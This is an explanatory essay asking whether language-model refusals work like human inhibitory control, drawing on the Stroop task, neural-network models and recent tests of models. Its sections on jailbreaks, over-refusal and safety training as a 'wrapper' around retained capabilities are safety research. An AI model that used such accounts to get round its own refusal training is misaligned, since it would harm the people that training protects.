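# Safety fine-tuning as inhibitory control: do refusals suppress what a language model learned in pretraining?

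## Trained habits, refusals and inhibitory control

Inhibitory control is the ability to avoid acting on a strong habitual response. Psychologists study it with tasks in which an instruction conflicts with a habit. In the best known, the Stroop task, a person sees the word RED in blue ink and must name the ink colour. Most adults have read every day since childhood but have rarely named ink colours, so "red" comes to mind first and the person has to say "blue" instead.

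A language model asked to help with a crime is in a position that looks similar. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives two possible answers to a question about how to embezzle money. The first states that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the second starts on the practical steps. A model that has learned from a vast amount of web text could continue with either, and its developers train it to give the first. An answer that declines a request is called a refusal.

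Some researchers already describe refusals in terms of self-control. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of activity inside language models, classes a failure to refuse as a "behavioural-control pathology". If refusals work by holding back a habit that remains intact, decades of experiments on human self-restraint should help predict when refusals fail. But developers who rely on those experiments could choose the wrong fix if refusals work in some other way.

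### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the words "So long and thanks for" give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each word of an answer thus becomes part of the cue for the next, and the opening words can steer everything that follows.

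In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, arithmetic, facts about authors and a good deal about crime, because all of these help with prediction. It answers questions only to the extent that answers tend to follow questions in text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

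That further training is called post-training and has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of instructions followed by good responses. In preference training, each instruction comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and the algorithm makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other. Lambert stresses that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards particular text, token by token, while preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Many developers add a stage that rewards correct solutions to problems in mathematics or logic. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

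Most refusals combine a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", with a rationale that gives the reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats the two separately. An account of refusals has to explain two kinds of error. A safety-trained model can give an answer it was trained to refuse, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak. A model can also refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about ending a running program that shares the words "kill" and "python" with a question about harming a snake.

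Researchers can use the log-probability margin to measure how close a model came to giving the other answer, which the output text alone does not show. The margin is the log-probability of the required answer minus that of the alternative. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. When the two answers differ in a single token, the softmax denominators cancel and the margin is the difference between two logits. Suppose that refusal is the required answer, and that its first token has a logit of 1 while the first token of a helpful answer has a logit of 4. The margin is −3, and the helpful opening is about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). Training could raise the refusal's logit to 7 or lower the helpful answer's logit to −2. Either change gives a margin of +3 and makes the refusal opening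 about 20 times as probable as the helpful one. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the margin alone whether training strengthened the refusal or weakened the helpful answer.

### Prepotent responses, and two ways of holding them back

A prepotent response is the response that a cue triggers most strongly because practice has most often tied it to that cue. Friedman and Miyake (2004), in *The Relations Among Inhibition and Interference Control Functions*, describe its inhibition as the ability to "deliberately suppress dominant, automatic, or prepotent responses". Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, gives a broader definition that also covers attention, thoughts and emotions, in which a person overrides a strong predisposition or an outside lure and does what is needed. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as deliberation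 in one. The looser definition at the start of this section does not require deliberation.

The prepotent response is harder to identify in a language model than in a person reading the word RED. A base model is trained to continue text the way such text usually continues. A web page that asks how to embezzle money might continue with advice, a joke, a lawyer's warning or another question. The habit of answering whatever a user asks owes much to supervised fine-tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as training on hundreds of thousands of questions and answers or other instructions. A refusal may therefore have to overcome a habit built in post-training, as well as anything left over from pretraining.

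The term "inhibitory control" covers two abilities. One is making the right response despite a stronger habit of making a different one. Examples include naming the ink colour of the word RED when it is printed in another colour, and pulling the one office door that opens towards you when every other door needs a push. The other ability is cancelling a response already under way. In the stop-signal task, a person presses a button as soon as a stimulus appears, but on a few trials a tone sounds just afterwards and the person must withhold the press. Diamond compares this to a batter checking a swing, and considers such tasks unusual cases of inhibitory control because the person stops one response without making another.

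Psychologists disagree about how much the two abilities share. Friedman and Miyake group the Stroop and stop-signal tasks together under the inhibition of prepotent responses. Wessel and Anderson note in *Neural mechanisms of domain-general inhibitory control* that most neuroscientists have studied stopping actions separately from suppressing memories or words. They propose that a common brain mechanism may serve both.

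The distinction matters for language models because a refusal is itself an answer. A model that refuses from its first word produces one string of tokens instead of another, which is closer to naming the ink color in a Stroop task than to withholding a button press. A model that starts to comply and then stops is a closer parallel to cancelling a response. A model that does well in one of these situations would not necessarily do well in the other.

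Holding back can be automatic and responding can take effort, although psychologists usually picture the reverse. *Automatic inhibition and habitual control* gives the example of a patient with social anxiety, whose prepotent tendency is to refrain from speaking in public and who needs effort to overcome it. After enough safety fine-tuning, refusal might likewise become a language model's strongest response to certain words. The model would then have to overcome a habit to answer a harmless question containing those words.

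### Three claims inside the comparison

Researchers who applied the idea of inhibitory control to other species had problems with loosely defined terms, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* recommends defining the ability clearly before designing a test for it. With language models, the main ambiguity is in the phrase "works like", as in "refusal works like inhibitory control". This can be a claim about behaviour, mechanism or prediction, and any one of these claims can be false while another is true.

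The behaviour claim is that refusals fail in the same conditions as human inhibition: when the competing habit is strong, when a second task takes up attention, after long effort, or when the signal to stop comes late. Researchers can test this by varying those conditions and counting failures, without looking inside the model, but the same pattern can have different causes. A model might refuse less reliably in the middle of a demanding task because something like attention has run short, or because its safety training contained few requests of that form.

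The mechanism claim is that a separate process holds back an intact response while the model is refusing. Failure rates alone cannot establish this. Friedman and Miyake, drawing on MacLeod and colleagues, point out that "inhibition" is one explanation of the effect called "interference", and that other mechanisms could produce the same effect. Diamond acknowledges that not everyone thinks the Stroop task requires inhibitory control, so the question is open even for people. Evidence that the response is intact also doesn't show that a process is restraining it. For example, a pianist who learns a new piece can still play the old one, but playing the new piece need not involve suppressing the old one.

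*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training at Anthropic as reinforcing some responses and "downweighting" harmful ones. This downweighting happens during training, when the algorithm changes the weights, whereas human inhibitory control operates at the moment of response, every time the conflict arises. If training has already made a harmful answer very improbable, there may be nothing left to restrain when a request comes in.

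The prediction claim is that results from human experiments can help researchers predict things about models that they would not otherwise have guessed. This requires more than a resemblance between models and people. Anyone who knows how fine-tuning works would expect a model to do worse on requests unlike its training examples, so getting that prediction right would not support the claim. A better test would use human data on, say, how late a stop signal can arrive before stopping becomes impossible to predict in advance how often a model should break off an answer at each point. The prediction claim and the mechanism claim could each be true without the other. An analogy can give correct predictions for the wrong reasons, and a model could have the proposed mechanism but with different weak points from the one in people.

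### Rival accounts of what safety training does

The inhibition account applies the mechanism claim to safety fine-tuning. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that such training often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities that stay in place. It contrasts this with data filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never acquires the capability. Two observations together would favour the inhibition account. First, researchers would find signs of the harmful answer inside the model while it refuses, though weaker than when it complies. Second, switching off a distinct component would bring the answer back at once and in full, with no new training.

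Wessel and Anderson's work suggests that this account comes in two versions. In what they call target inhibition, control acts on the unwanted response itself, which often remains harder to retrieve for a while afterwards. In input inhibition, control blocks the signals that would have triggered the response, and the response need not be harder to retrieve later. In a language model, target inhibition would mean that the harmful answer becomes active and something then suppresses it. Input inhibition would prevent the request from activating the answer at all, so a search for a partly formed harmful reply could find nothing even though inhibition had occurred.

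According to the replacement account, safety training overwrites the old response, so the cue that once led to a harmful answer now leads to a refusal. Disabling the refusal would then produce confused or unrelated text, and retraining the model to comply would take about as long as teaching a model that had never had the habit of complying. However, safety training could erase the tendency to answer a certain kind of request and leave the underlying knowledge untouched, so a model that still discusses embezzlement competently in an essay on fraud would not refute the account.

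On the competing-response account, the old response survives unrestrained, but training strengthens a second response, the refusal, until it usually wins. Neuroscience has a close counterpart. *A unified framework for inhibitory control* (Munakata et al., 2011) distinguishes two effects of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that maintains information about current goals. The prefrontal cortex can shut down processing across a whole region below the cortex, an effect called directed global inhibition. Within the cortex, it works indirectly by exciting the option that fits the goal, which then outcompetes the others.

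The example with logits shows that the margin between two answers cannot distinguish competition from inhibition, because strengthening the winner and weakening the loser can produce the same odds. Telling them apart requires interventions. If refusals win by competition, strengthening any third response, such as a change of subject, should displace the harmful answer about as well as a refusal does, and gradually weakening the refusal should let compliance return gradually. If refusals depend on a dedicated inhibitory mechanism, that mechanism should lower the activity behind the harmful answer even when no alternative is strong.

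Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the model behaves. This account fits competition better than restraint. A model may refuse to help with embezzlement because a decent assistant would refuse, much as an honest accountant turns down the same request without fighting an urge to steal. If they are right, refusals should shift when training on an unrelated subject changes the character.

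How much of the old response survives may also depend on how much post-training a model has had. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, that post-training mostly draws out what the base model can already do, and expects this to hold mainly for lighter post-training. Developers of leading models now use far more computing power for post-training than before. This makes replacement more plausible than it was in early chat models, but does not show that it happens.

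The detector account places the failure earlier, when the model has to recognise an input as one to refuse. On this account, safety training teaches that recognition, and an input that escapes it gets an ordinary answer without any conflict, so inhibition has not failed. Xue and colleagues give a version of this in their work on over-refusal. Their "refusal triggers" are cues in the wording of the training examples that come to elicit refusals, and some of those cues are harmless in themselves. A detector of this kind would miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and wrongly flag harmless ones in familiar wording. The account would be supported if failures depended on how unfamiliar the input was and had little to do with how well practised the forbidden answer was.

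The detector account can be true alongside inhibition or competition, since something has to trigger the process that suppresses a response or strengthens a rival to it. For any particular jailbreak, researchers can ask whether the model registered the request as harmful. If its internal activity matched its activity on requests it refuses, but it complied anyway, the failure was in inhibition or in the competition between responses. If the activity looked like its activity on an everyday question, the detector failed, and stronger inhibition would not have helped.

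## The Stroop task: why a well-practised response intrudes

The Stroop task is the most thoroughly studied case of a habit intruding on an instruction. Experiments show how practice determines which response intrudes, and a small neural network reproduces many of the results. The network also makes the comparison with refusals precise enough to yield predictions.

### Stroop's experiments

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, J. Ridley Stroop (1935) used a main test sheet of colour names (red, blue, green, brown and purple), each printed in the ink of another of these colours. He first asked 70 college students to read the words aloud and ignore the ink. They took 43.3 seconds on average to read 100 words, against 41.0 seconds for the same words in black, a difference he did not consider reliable.

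In the second experiment, 100 students instead named the ink colours and ignored the words. They took 110.3 seconds for 100 items, but 63.3 seconds when the same colours appeared as solid squares. The conflicting words added 47 seconds, or 74%.

Later experimenters timed single items. McAuley and Wiles (1998), in *Learning and Automaticity*, give human times of 650 milliseconds for naming a colour with no competing word, 860 when the word names a different colour (an incongruent trial) and 570 when it names the same colour (a congruent trial). Times for reading the word barely change across the same three conditions, at 450, 460 and 445 milliseconds. The loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent trials is called Stroop interference.

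Stroop attributed the difference to training, which differs in consistency as well as amount. People nearly always respond to a printed word by reading it, but they may respond to a colour by admiring it, naming it, reaching for it or avoiding it.

His third experiment tested whether practice could remove the interference. Thirty-two students named the ink colours of conflicting colour words for eight days, 200 words a day, and their average time for 50 items fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. They also got faster at naming plain patches of colour, from 28.7 to 24.7 seconds. The extra time due to the words fell from about 21 seconds to about 8, so practice reduced the interference but did not remove it.

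The practice also slowed reading. The students took 19.4 seconds to read 50 conflicting words before the practice and 34.8 seconds after it. The next day, after a single session of reading such words, they took 22.0 seconds. Stroop concluded that reviving an old association is easier than strengthening a new one that competes with it, although he could not separate the effect of the session from that of a day's break with this design. The slowdown may not occur reliably. In experiments that the psychologist Colin MacLeod published in 1998, five or ten days of practice at colour naming reduced interference from the words but did not make ink colours interfere with reading.

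### Reversing the interference

MacLeod, in *The Stroop Effect*, describes two results that count against the idea that words interfere with colour naming because people read faster than they name colours, so the word arrives first. Glaser and Glaser showed people the colour well before the word, and the colour still did not interfere with reading. Dunbar and MacLeod turned words upside down or backwards, which made reading slower than colour naming, yet the words interfered as much as upright ones.

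In 1988, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar tested the role of practice directly by teaching people a new habit, calling four unfamiliar shapes by colour names such as "red" and "blue". The shapes were white during training. In the tests, they appeared in colours that matched or contradicted their names, and people gave either the shape's learned name or its ink colour.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, report that after one day of training, with 72 trials for each shape, people named shapes over 100 milliseconds more slowly than colours. Conflicting ink colours slowed shape naming, while the shapes had no effect on colour naming. By day 5, after 504 trials per shape, each task interfered with the other. By day 20, after 2,520 trials per shape, people named shapes slightly faster than colours. The shapes interfered strongly with colour naming, and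 ink colour had much less effect on shape naming than before.

Colour naming is thus a weaker response than reading but a stronger one than a newly learned shape name. Psychologists had often sorted processes into automatic ones, which run without attention, and controlled ones, which need it. By the usual tests, colour naming would belong in both groups. MacLeod and Dunbar proposed instead that automaticity is a matter of degree and that interference depends on how well practised each response is relative to the other.

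### A network with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a neural network to show how this could work. The basic version has an input unit for each of two ink colours, red and green, and one for each of the words RED and GREEN. The ink units feed two intermediate units, which form the colour pathway, and the word units feed two others, which form the word pathway. Each intermediate unit adds up its weighted inputs and converts the total, x, into an activation between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x).

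Both pathways lead to the same two output units, "red" and "green", so they can conflict. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, the colour pathway raises the activation of "red" and lowers that of "green", while the word pathway does the reverse. Activation builds up over many cycles. Each answer has a counter that gathers noisy evidence according to how much more active its output unit is than the other, and the first counter to reach a threshold determines the response. The number of cycles this takes represents reaction time.

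The instruction enters through two task units, one for colour naming and one for word reading. Each task unit makes its own pathway more responsive but carries no information about which colour is correct. Every intermediate unit has a bias, a constant built-in input, of about −4. This puts it on the flat lower part of the logistic curve, where further input changes its activation very little. An active task unit adds 4 to the input of the intermediate units in its pathway, which moves them to the steep middle of the curve, where the same change in input has a much larger effect.

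The strength of each pathway comes from training. Cohen and colleagues showed the network words ten times as often as colours, and after each pass an algorithm adjusted the connections to reduce the error. Ratios from 5:1 to 20:1 gave comparable results after the researchers adjusted other settings. No training item combined a word with an ink colour, so the network had no practice at resolving conflict before the test.

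In their model, the word intrudes because training strengthened its pathway more than the colour pathway. Connections from the inputs started at 2 in both pathways and rose to 2.63 for words and 2.20 for colours. During colour naming, an intermediate unit in the word pathway receives 2.63 from its input and −4 from its bias, a total of −1.37, which gives an activation of 0.20. An ignored colour produces only 0.14 during word reading. When colour is the task, the task unit cancels the bias and the colour's intermediate unit reaches 0.90. Some of the word's activity still reaches the output units, amplified by stronger connections, but usually only enough to delay the right answer.

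The network reproduced the main Stroop findings. It read words faster than it named colours, and ink colour had almost no effect on its reading. Conflicting words slowed its colour naming more than matching words sped it up. This asymmetry arises because the logistic curve flattens near the top, so extra support for an already active answer raises its activation less than equal opposition lowers it.

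To simulate the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added an untrained third pathway and gave it as many trials per shape as people had received. The interference reversed, as it had in people. The fit was poorer in the middle of training, when people showed substantial interference in both directions and the network showed little. The researchers also had to add a second, indirect route to represent the deliberate strategies people use on a new task, because without it the network was too slow at naming shapes early in training.

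In another simulation, they reduced the activation of the task units. This slowed both tasks, but it slowed colour naming more. The network also needed more task activation to name a colour against a conflicting word than against a conflicting shape that it had only begun to learn. So an instruction must provide more support when the competing response is stronger.

### An illustrative calculation

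A much simpler calculation shows how practice and instruction can trade off. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let w be the strength of the word pathway, c the strength of the colour pathway, and g the goal support, meaning the boost that the instruction gives to the colour response. If the two responses compete through the softmax function that language models use to choose tokens, then

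P(colour) = exp(c + g) / [exp(c + g) + exp(w)].

| Situation | w | c | g | Margin, c + g − w | P(colour) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Stronger word habit | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Original habit, half the goal support | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the starting case, the word pathway is twice as strong as the colour pathway, but the instruction supports the colour response enough to make it the more likely one. Strengthening the word pathway makes the wrong response more likely than the right one, even though the instruction's support is unchanged. Halving that support instead, with both pathways unchanged, makes the two responses equally likely. An observer who saw only the errors could not tell whether the word pathway had strengthened or the instruction's support had weakened.

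The network of Cohen and colleagues differs from this sum in three ways. The formula adds goal support directly to the correct answer, whereas a task unit in the network only makes a pathway more responsive and favours neither "red" nor "green" until a colour appears. The formula also counts the word habit at full strength, but the network damps the word pathway during colour naming. Finally, the formula gives only a probability, while the network also gives a reaction time. Reaction times matter for the comparison with people because Stroop interference in healthy adults is mostly slower correct answers and only partly errors.

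### Whether Stroop performance involves inhibition

The network resolves the conflict mainly by supporting the weaker response. Cohen and colleagues suspected that in people, attention both strengthens the relevant pathway and suppresses the irrelevant one. As evidence that suppression takes effort, they noted that people respond more slowly even to neutral items when these are mixed with conflicting ones. But their simulations reproduced the main effects without actively suppressing the word pathway, which stayed at its unresponsive resting level.

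*In Opposition to Inhibition* (MacLeod, Dodd and colleagues, 2003) argues that psychologists should stop treating interference as evidence of inhibition. MacLeod and colleagues say it is circular to infer inhibition from interference and then explain the interference by inhibition. They accept that neurons inhibit one another, but deny that this is evidence that thoughts or responses do. On their reading, the negative connections in Cohen and colleagues' network implement competition between responses.

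One of their arguments uses made-up words. If interference came from inhibiting a word's stored representation, a pronounceable string such as DRAL, which has none, should cause little or no interference. But compared with a row of asterisks, such strings slow colour naming about as much as ordinary words do. This is weaker evidence about colour words, which interfere much more. In a 1964 experiment that MacLeod describes, George Klein found that words for colours not among the inks interfered half as much as words for the ink colours, and words unrelated to colour interfered even less. Inhibition could therefore still contribute to the large effect of RED in blue ink, even if it doesn't contribute to the small effect of DRAL.

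Their other argument is that a model can explain the Stroop findings without inhibition. *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) reviewed some 400 studies and listed 18 reliable findings that any theory should explain. According to MacLeod and colleagues, a model by Ardi Roelofs accounts for most of them, and for more than Cohen and colleagues' network does. Roelofs's model uses rules that select the response the task requires, so inhibition isn't necessary to explain the data, although people might still use it.

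The best case for inhibition comes from an after-effect called negative priming. Suppose someone sees RED in blue ink and answers "blue", then sees GREEN in red ink. They answer "red" more slowly than they would have if the previous word had been unrelated. Supporters of inhibition say that the person suppressed "red" on the first trial and that the suppression has not yet worn off. MacLeod and colleagues prefer a memory-based explanation, in which the second item reminds the person of having just ignored "red", and they need time to resolve the conflict. They concede that they cannot rule out inhibition.

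The dispute continued in *Essays on the Concept of Inhibition* (Anderson, Buzsáki and colleagues, 2006), where Lynn Hasher treats inhibition as a mechanism for controlling attention and MacLeod asks whether it is "Elusive or Illusion?"

If people had a general ability to inhibit, those who did well on one inhibition task should tend to do well on others. In *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?*, Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018) gave younger and older adults 11 established tasks, including Stroop and stop-signal tasks, and found only weak correlations between the scores. The best-fitting statistical model had two separate factors, one for restraining dominant responses and one for resisting distraction, but it explained little of the variation.

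Weak correlations can also come from poor measurement. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The Reliability Paradox*, tested people twice on seven classic tasks and found that many scores were too unstable to rank individuals well. The Stroop effect is a good experimental result partly because nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but this also makes it hard to tell people apart. Unreliable scores weaken the correlation between tests. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between scores is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3.

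Unreliability probably does not explain everything, since Rey-Mermet and colleagues reported good reliability for their own measures, though only within a single study, not across repeated testing. Either way, their results give little reason to expect that a language model's score on a Stroop test will predict how reliably it refuses. Researchers would have to measure each separately and check whether they correlate across models.

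### Predictions for language models

The predictions below are the same whether people inhibit the word or support the colour, because in both accounts the outcome depends on relative strength. When the predictions are applied to refusals, the word pathway stands for the continuation learned in pretraining, the colour pathway for the refusal learned in safety fine-tuning, and the task unit for whatever makes the model apply its safety training to the request. That could include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

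First, failures should become more common as the pretrained continuation gets stronger relative to later training. In Cohen and colleagues' network, practice had diminishing returns. The gap between the network's colour-naming time and its fastest possible time was roughly proportional to the number of training passes raised to the power −0.67, so ten times as much practice left about a fifth of the gap. A pretraining corpus millions of times larger than a set of refusal examples therefore need not make the pretrained continuation millions of times stronger.

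Cohen and colleagues note that their network also forms stronger connections when a cue always leads to the same response. By that reasoning, the opening of a famous speech should trigger a very strong continuation, because the same words nearly always follow it. A request for help with embezzlement should trigger a weaker one, since web pages continue it in many ways. Researchers could estimate this strength from the log-probability that the base model gives to the forbidden answer, then check whether the safety-trained model fails more often when that log-probability is high.

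They would need to compare requests that resemble the safety training data equally closely, so that the detector account could not explain the difference. If the competing habit comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning, they would instead need to measure how strongly the model favours the helpful answer after it has been trained to follow instructions but before it has been trained to refuse.

Second, stronger goal support should reduce failures, especially where the two responses are closely matched. In the illustrative calculation, adding 1 to the goal support raises the probability of the right response from 0.82 to 0.92 in the starting case, but from 0.38 to 0.62 when the word habit is stronger. A clearer instruction, or a reminder just before the answer, should therefore make little difference to requests that a model already refuses reliably. Goal support can also fail in people who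 still remember the instruction, a failure psychologists call goal neglect.

Both effects should appear in the log-probability margin before they appear in the answers. A person facing a conflict can take longer and still respond correctly, but a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, however close the candidates are in probability. The nearest equivalent of a slow correct response is therefore a refusal with a small log-probability margin.

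Third, enough training should reverse the direction of interference. Over-refusal would then be the counterpart of the shapes' effect on colour naming after 20 days. The human data suggest that both errors are common partway through safety training, when a model still answers some harmful requests but already refuses some harmless ones. The network, which is the best-known model of the human experiment, showed little interference in either direction at that stage, so it gives developers a different prediction.

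## Stroop tests given to language models

A text-only model cannot see ink colour, so researchers build the Stroop conflict from text instead. The most tightly controlled version gives a familiar word a temporary new meaning and measures how much the old meaning still affects the answer. Others make a word conflict with a written colour label, or a letter with its neighbours, and a few show coloured words to models that accept images. None of these tests involves refusals, but they check whether habits and instructions compete in language models roughly as they do in people.

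### Redefining a familiar word

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The required answer is "forest", and the competing answer is "hospital", a word normally associated with "doctor". A control prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a bland word such as "class" and is otherwise identical, so any change in the margin between "forest" and "hospital" must come from the familiar word.

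In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, the log-probability margin of "forest" over "hospital" averaged 16.64 nats (natural-logarithm units) with six bland words and fell to 8.03 with "doctor". Wang calls the difference, 8.61 nats, the interference. This means "doctor" cut the odds in favour of "forest" by a factor of about 5,500. "Forest" was still about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so nobody reading the output would have noticed a conflict.

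The "doctor" item is an extreme case. Wang ran 176 items in four prompt formats on 11 open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. Arbitrary redefinitions, like the doctor item, produced the most interference on average (3.97 nats), and redefining a word as its opposite, as in "small means big", produced the least (1.16 nats).

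Wang also measured the strength of each habit by asking for a word related to "doctor" with no glossary and comparing the log-probabilities of "hospital" and "forest". In a regression that controlled for word frequency, prompt format, model size and several other factors, each extra nat of preference for the familiar word was associated with 0.114 nats more interference. This supports the prediction that stronger habits interfere more.

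The effect is small, however. If habit and instruction added up, each extra nat of habit would reduce the margin by about one nat. A slope of 0.114 suggests that the instruction already weakens the habit, much as the colour-naming task leaves the word pathway unresponsive in Cohen and colleagues' network, but an imprecise measure of habit strength would also flatten the slope. If refusals followed the same slope, a 10-nat stronger habit of giving a harmful answer would reduce the refusal's margin by only about 1.1 nats, which could change the outcome only if the margin was already small.

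The slope for opposites was 0.026, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.150 to 0.202 for the other three kinds of redefinition. Wang points out that the wording may be responsible, because the prompts for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it. Opposites are also strongly associated with each other, so "small" may by itself prime "big" and support the required answer along with its rival.

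In the regression, instruction tuning and model size both reduced interference, with coefficients of −0.74 for instruction tuning and −0.32 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. But the effect of tuning was not consistent across the pairs of base and tuned models. It raised interference in the two smallest pairs and lowered it in the three larger ones. Antonym items account for more than four-fifths of the drop in each of those three. In Mistral-7B, tuning cut interference on antonym items from 1.87 to 0.34 but raised it on arbitrary redefinitions from 3.94 to 5.06. These results are therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning generally weakens associations from pretraining.

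### Lowering the rival and supporting the answer

To find out what could undo the interference, Wang used activation patching. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Wang saved the activations from the control prompt and copied some of them into the model while it processed the conflict prompt. The copies went in at three positions: the word being defined, the new meaning given in the definition, and the later word in the question. For the doctor item, these would be "doctor", "forest" and the second "doctor".

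The experiment used antonym items and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Copying all three activations restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin, depending on the model. Copying any two of them at the same layer restored less.

Wang then kept the copies at the first and third positions but took the activation for the new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average margin was smaller than with no patching. In Gemma-2-2B, the matching copies lowered the rival's logit by 3.72 and barely changed the required answer's, so the margin grew by 3.89. The mismatched copies lowered the rival's logit further, by 6.02, but lowered the required answer's by 8.04, so the margin shrank by about 2.

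Suppressing the familiar answer was therefore not enough, because the required answer also had to be strengthened. If the same holds for refusals, an intervention that made a harmful answer less likely could still fail by weakening the refusal even more, and a researcher who tracked only the harmful answer would count it as a success.

The result doesn't show that support accounts for the whole effect, because with the matching copies, nearly all of Gemma-2-2B's gain came from the rival's fall, while the required answer held steady. It also doesn't show that the models inhibit anything by themselves, since the copying was an outside intervention that removed traces of the familiar word. The mismatched copies usually came from an item with a different required answer, so some of the lost support may reflect having the wrong word in that position. Wang suggests repeating the test with donor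 items that share the required answer.

### A comparison with people

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the text version of the Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink colour, and the model has to name the label and ignore the word.

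The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent trials to 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On incongruent trials, the models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people, so most of the models' errors were the kind that Stroop interference would produce.

Two of the other tasks also test control over a response. In the flanker task, the model must report the direction of a central arrow and ignore the surrounding arrows, which may point the other way. In the go/no-go task, it must respond to one colour and withhold the response to others.

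| Measure, in percentage points | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stroop: extra errors under conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors under conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

The nine larger models came much closer to people on the Stroop task. Their excess interference was 4.3 points, and the uncertainty interval includes zero. Only three of the nine showed more interference than the human average. But across all 54 models, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and Stroop interference. On the flanker task, the larger models did no better than the rest.

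The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses error rates, while most human interference appears in reaction times, which Hou and colleagues' text version doesn't record.

Replacing ink with a written label also changes the conflict, because the word and the label are both text. Unequal practice at reading and colour naming therefore can't explain why models answer with the word. They might do so because of position in the prompt or from misinterpreting the instruction about which item to name. Wang's test is more informative about habits from pretraining because it measures the strength of each one.

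In the go/no-go task, none of the nine larger models responded when it should have withheld. This is less impressive than it looks, because the models had no deadline and no movement to cancel. A person doing the task has to respond quickly, and a finger already moving towards a key is hard to stop. The models withheld a response by answering WITHHOLD, so the task was a choice between two labels. A model that gave that answer on every trial would also make no false alarms, so their absence means little without the rate of correct responses to the go colour. The text version may still be a fair parallel to a refusal that starts with the first word, but it doesn't test whether a model can break off an answer halfway.

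It is also unclear whether these tasks measure a common ability in language models. Hou and colleagues tested whether grouping the 13 tasks by intended ability, such as cognitive control or working memory, helped predict scores in model families left out of the analysis. About 15% of random groupings of the same sizes predicted them at least as well. Stroop scores correlated with memory for strings of digits at 0.44 in models, compared with 0.06 in people. A model's Stroop score may therefore partly reflect general competence.

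### Flankers and written reasoning

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, used a flanker task with letters. The model might have to say "yes" if the middle letter is C and "no" if it is B, when the letters on both sides call for the opposite answer. Six open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families got 40% to 60% of these conflicting strings right, averaged over 30 versions of the prompt. People get 93% to 96%. Even when the models were right, they assigned a lower probability to the correct answer if the surrounding letters conflicted with it. Interference therefore showed up in the probabilities of correct answers, as it did in Wang's margins.

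Hou and colleagues found a smaller average effect with arrows, but many of their models did poorly even on congruent trials, where all the arrows agreed. When a model is already guessing, conflict can't lower its accuracy much. Among the 18 models that scored above chance on congruent trials, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it does in people.

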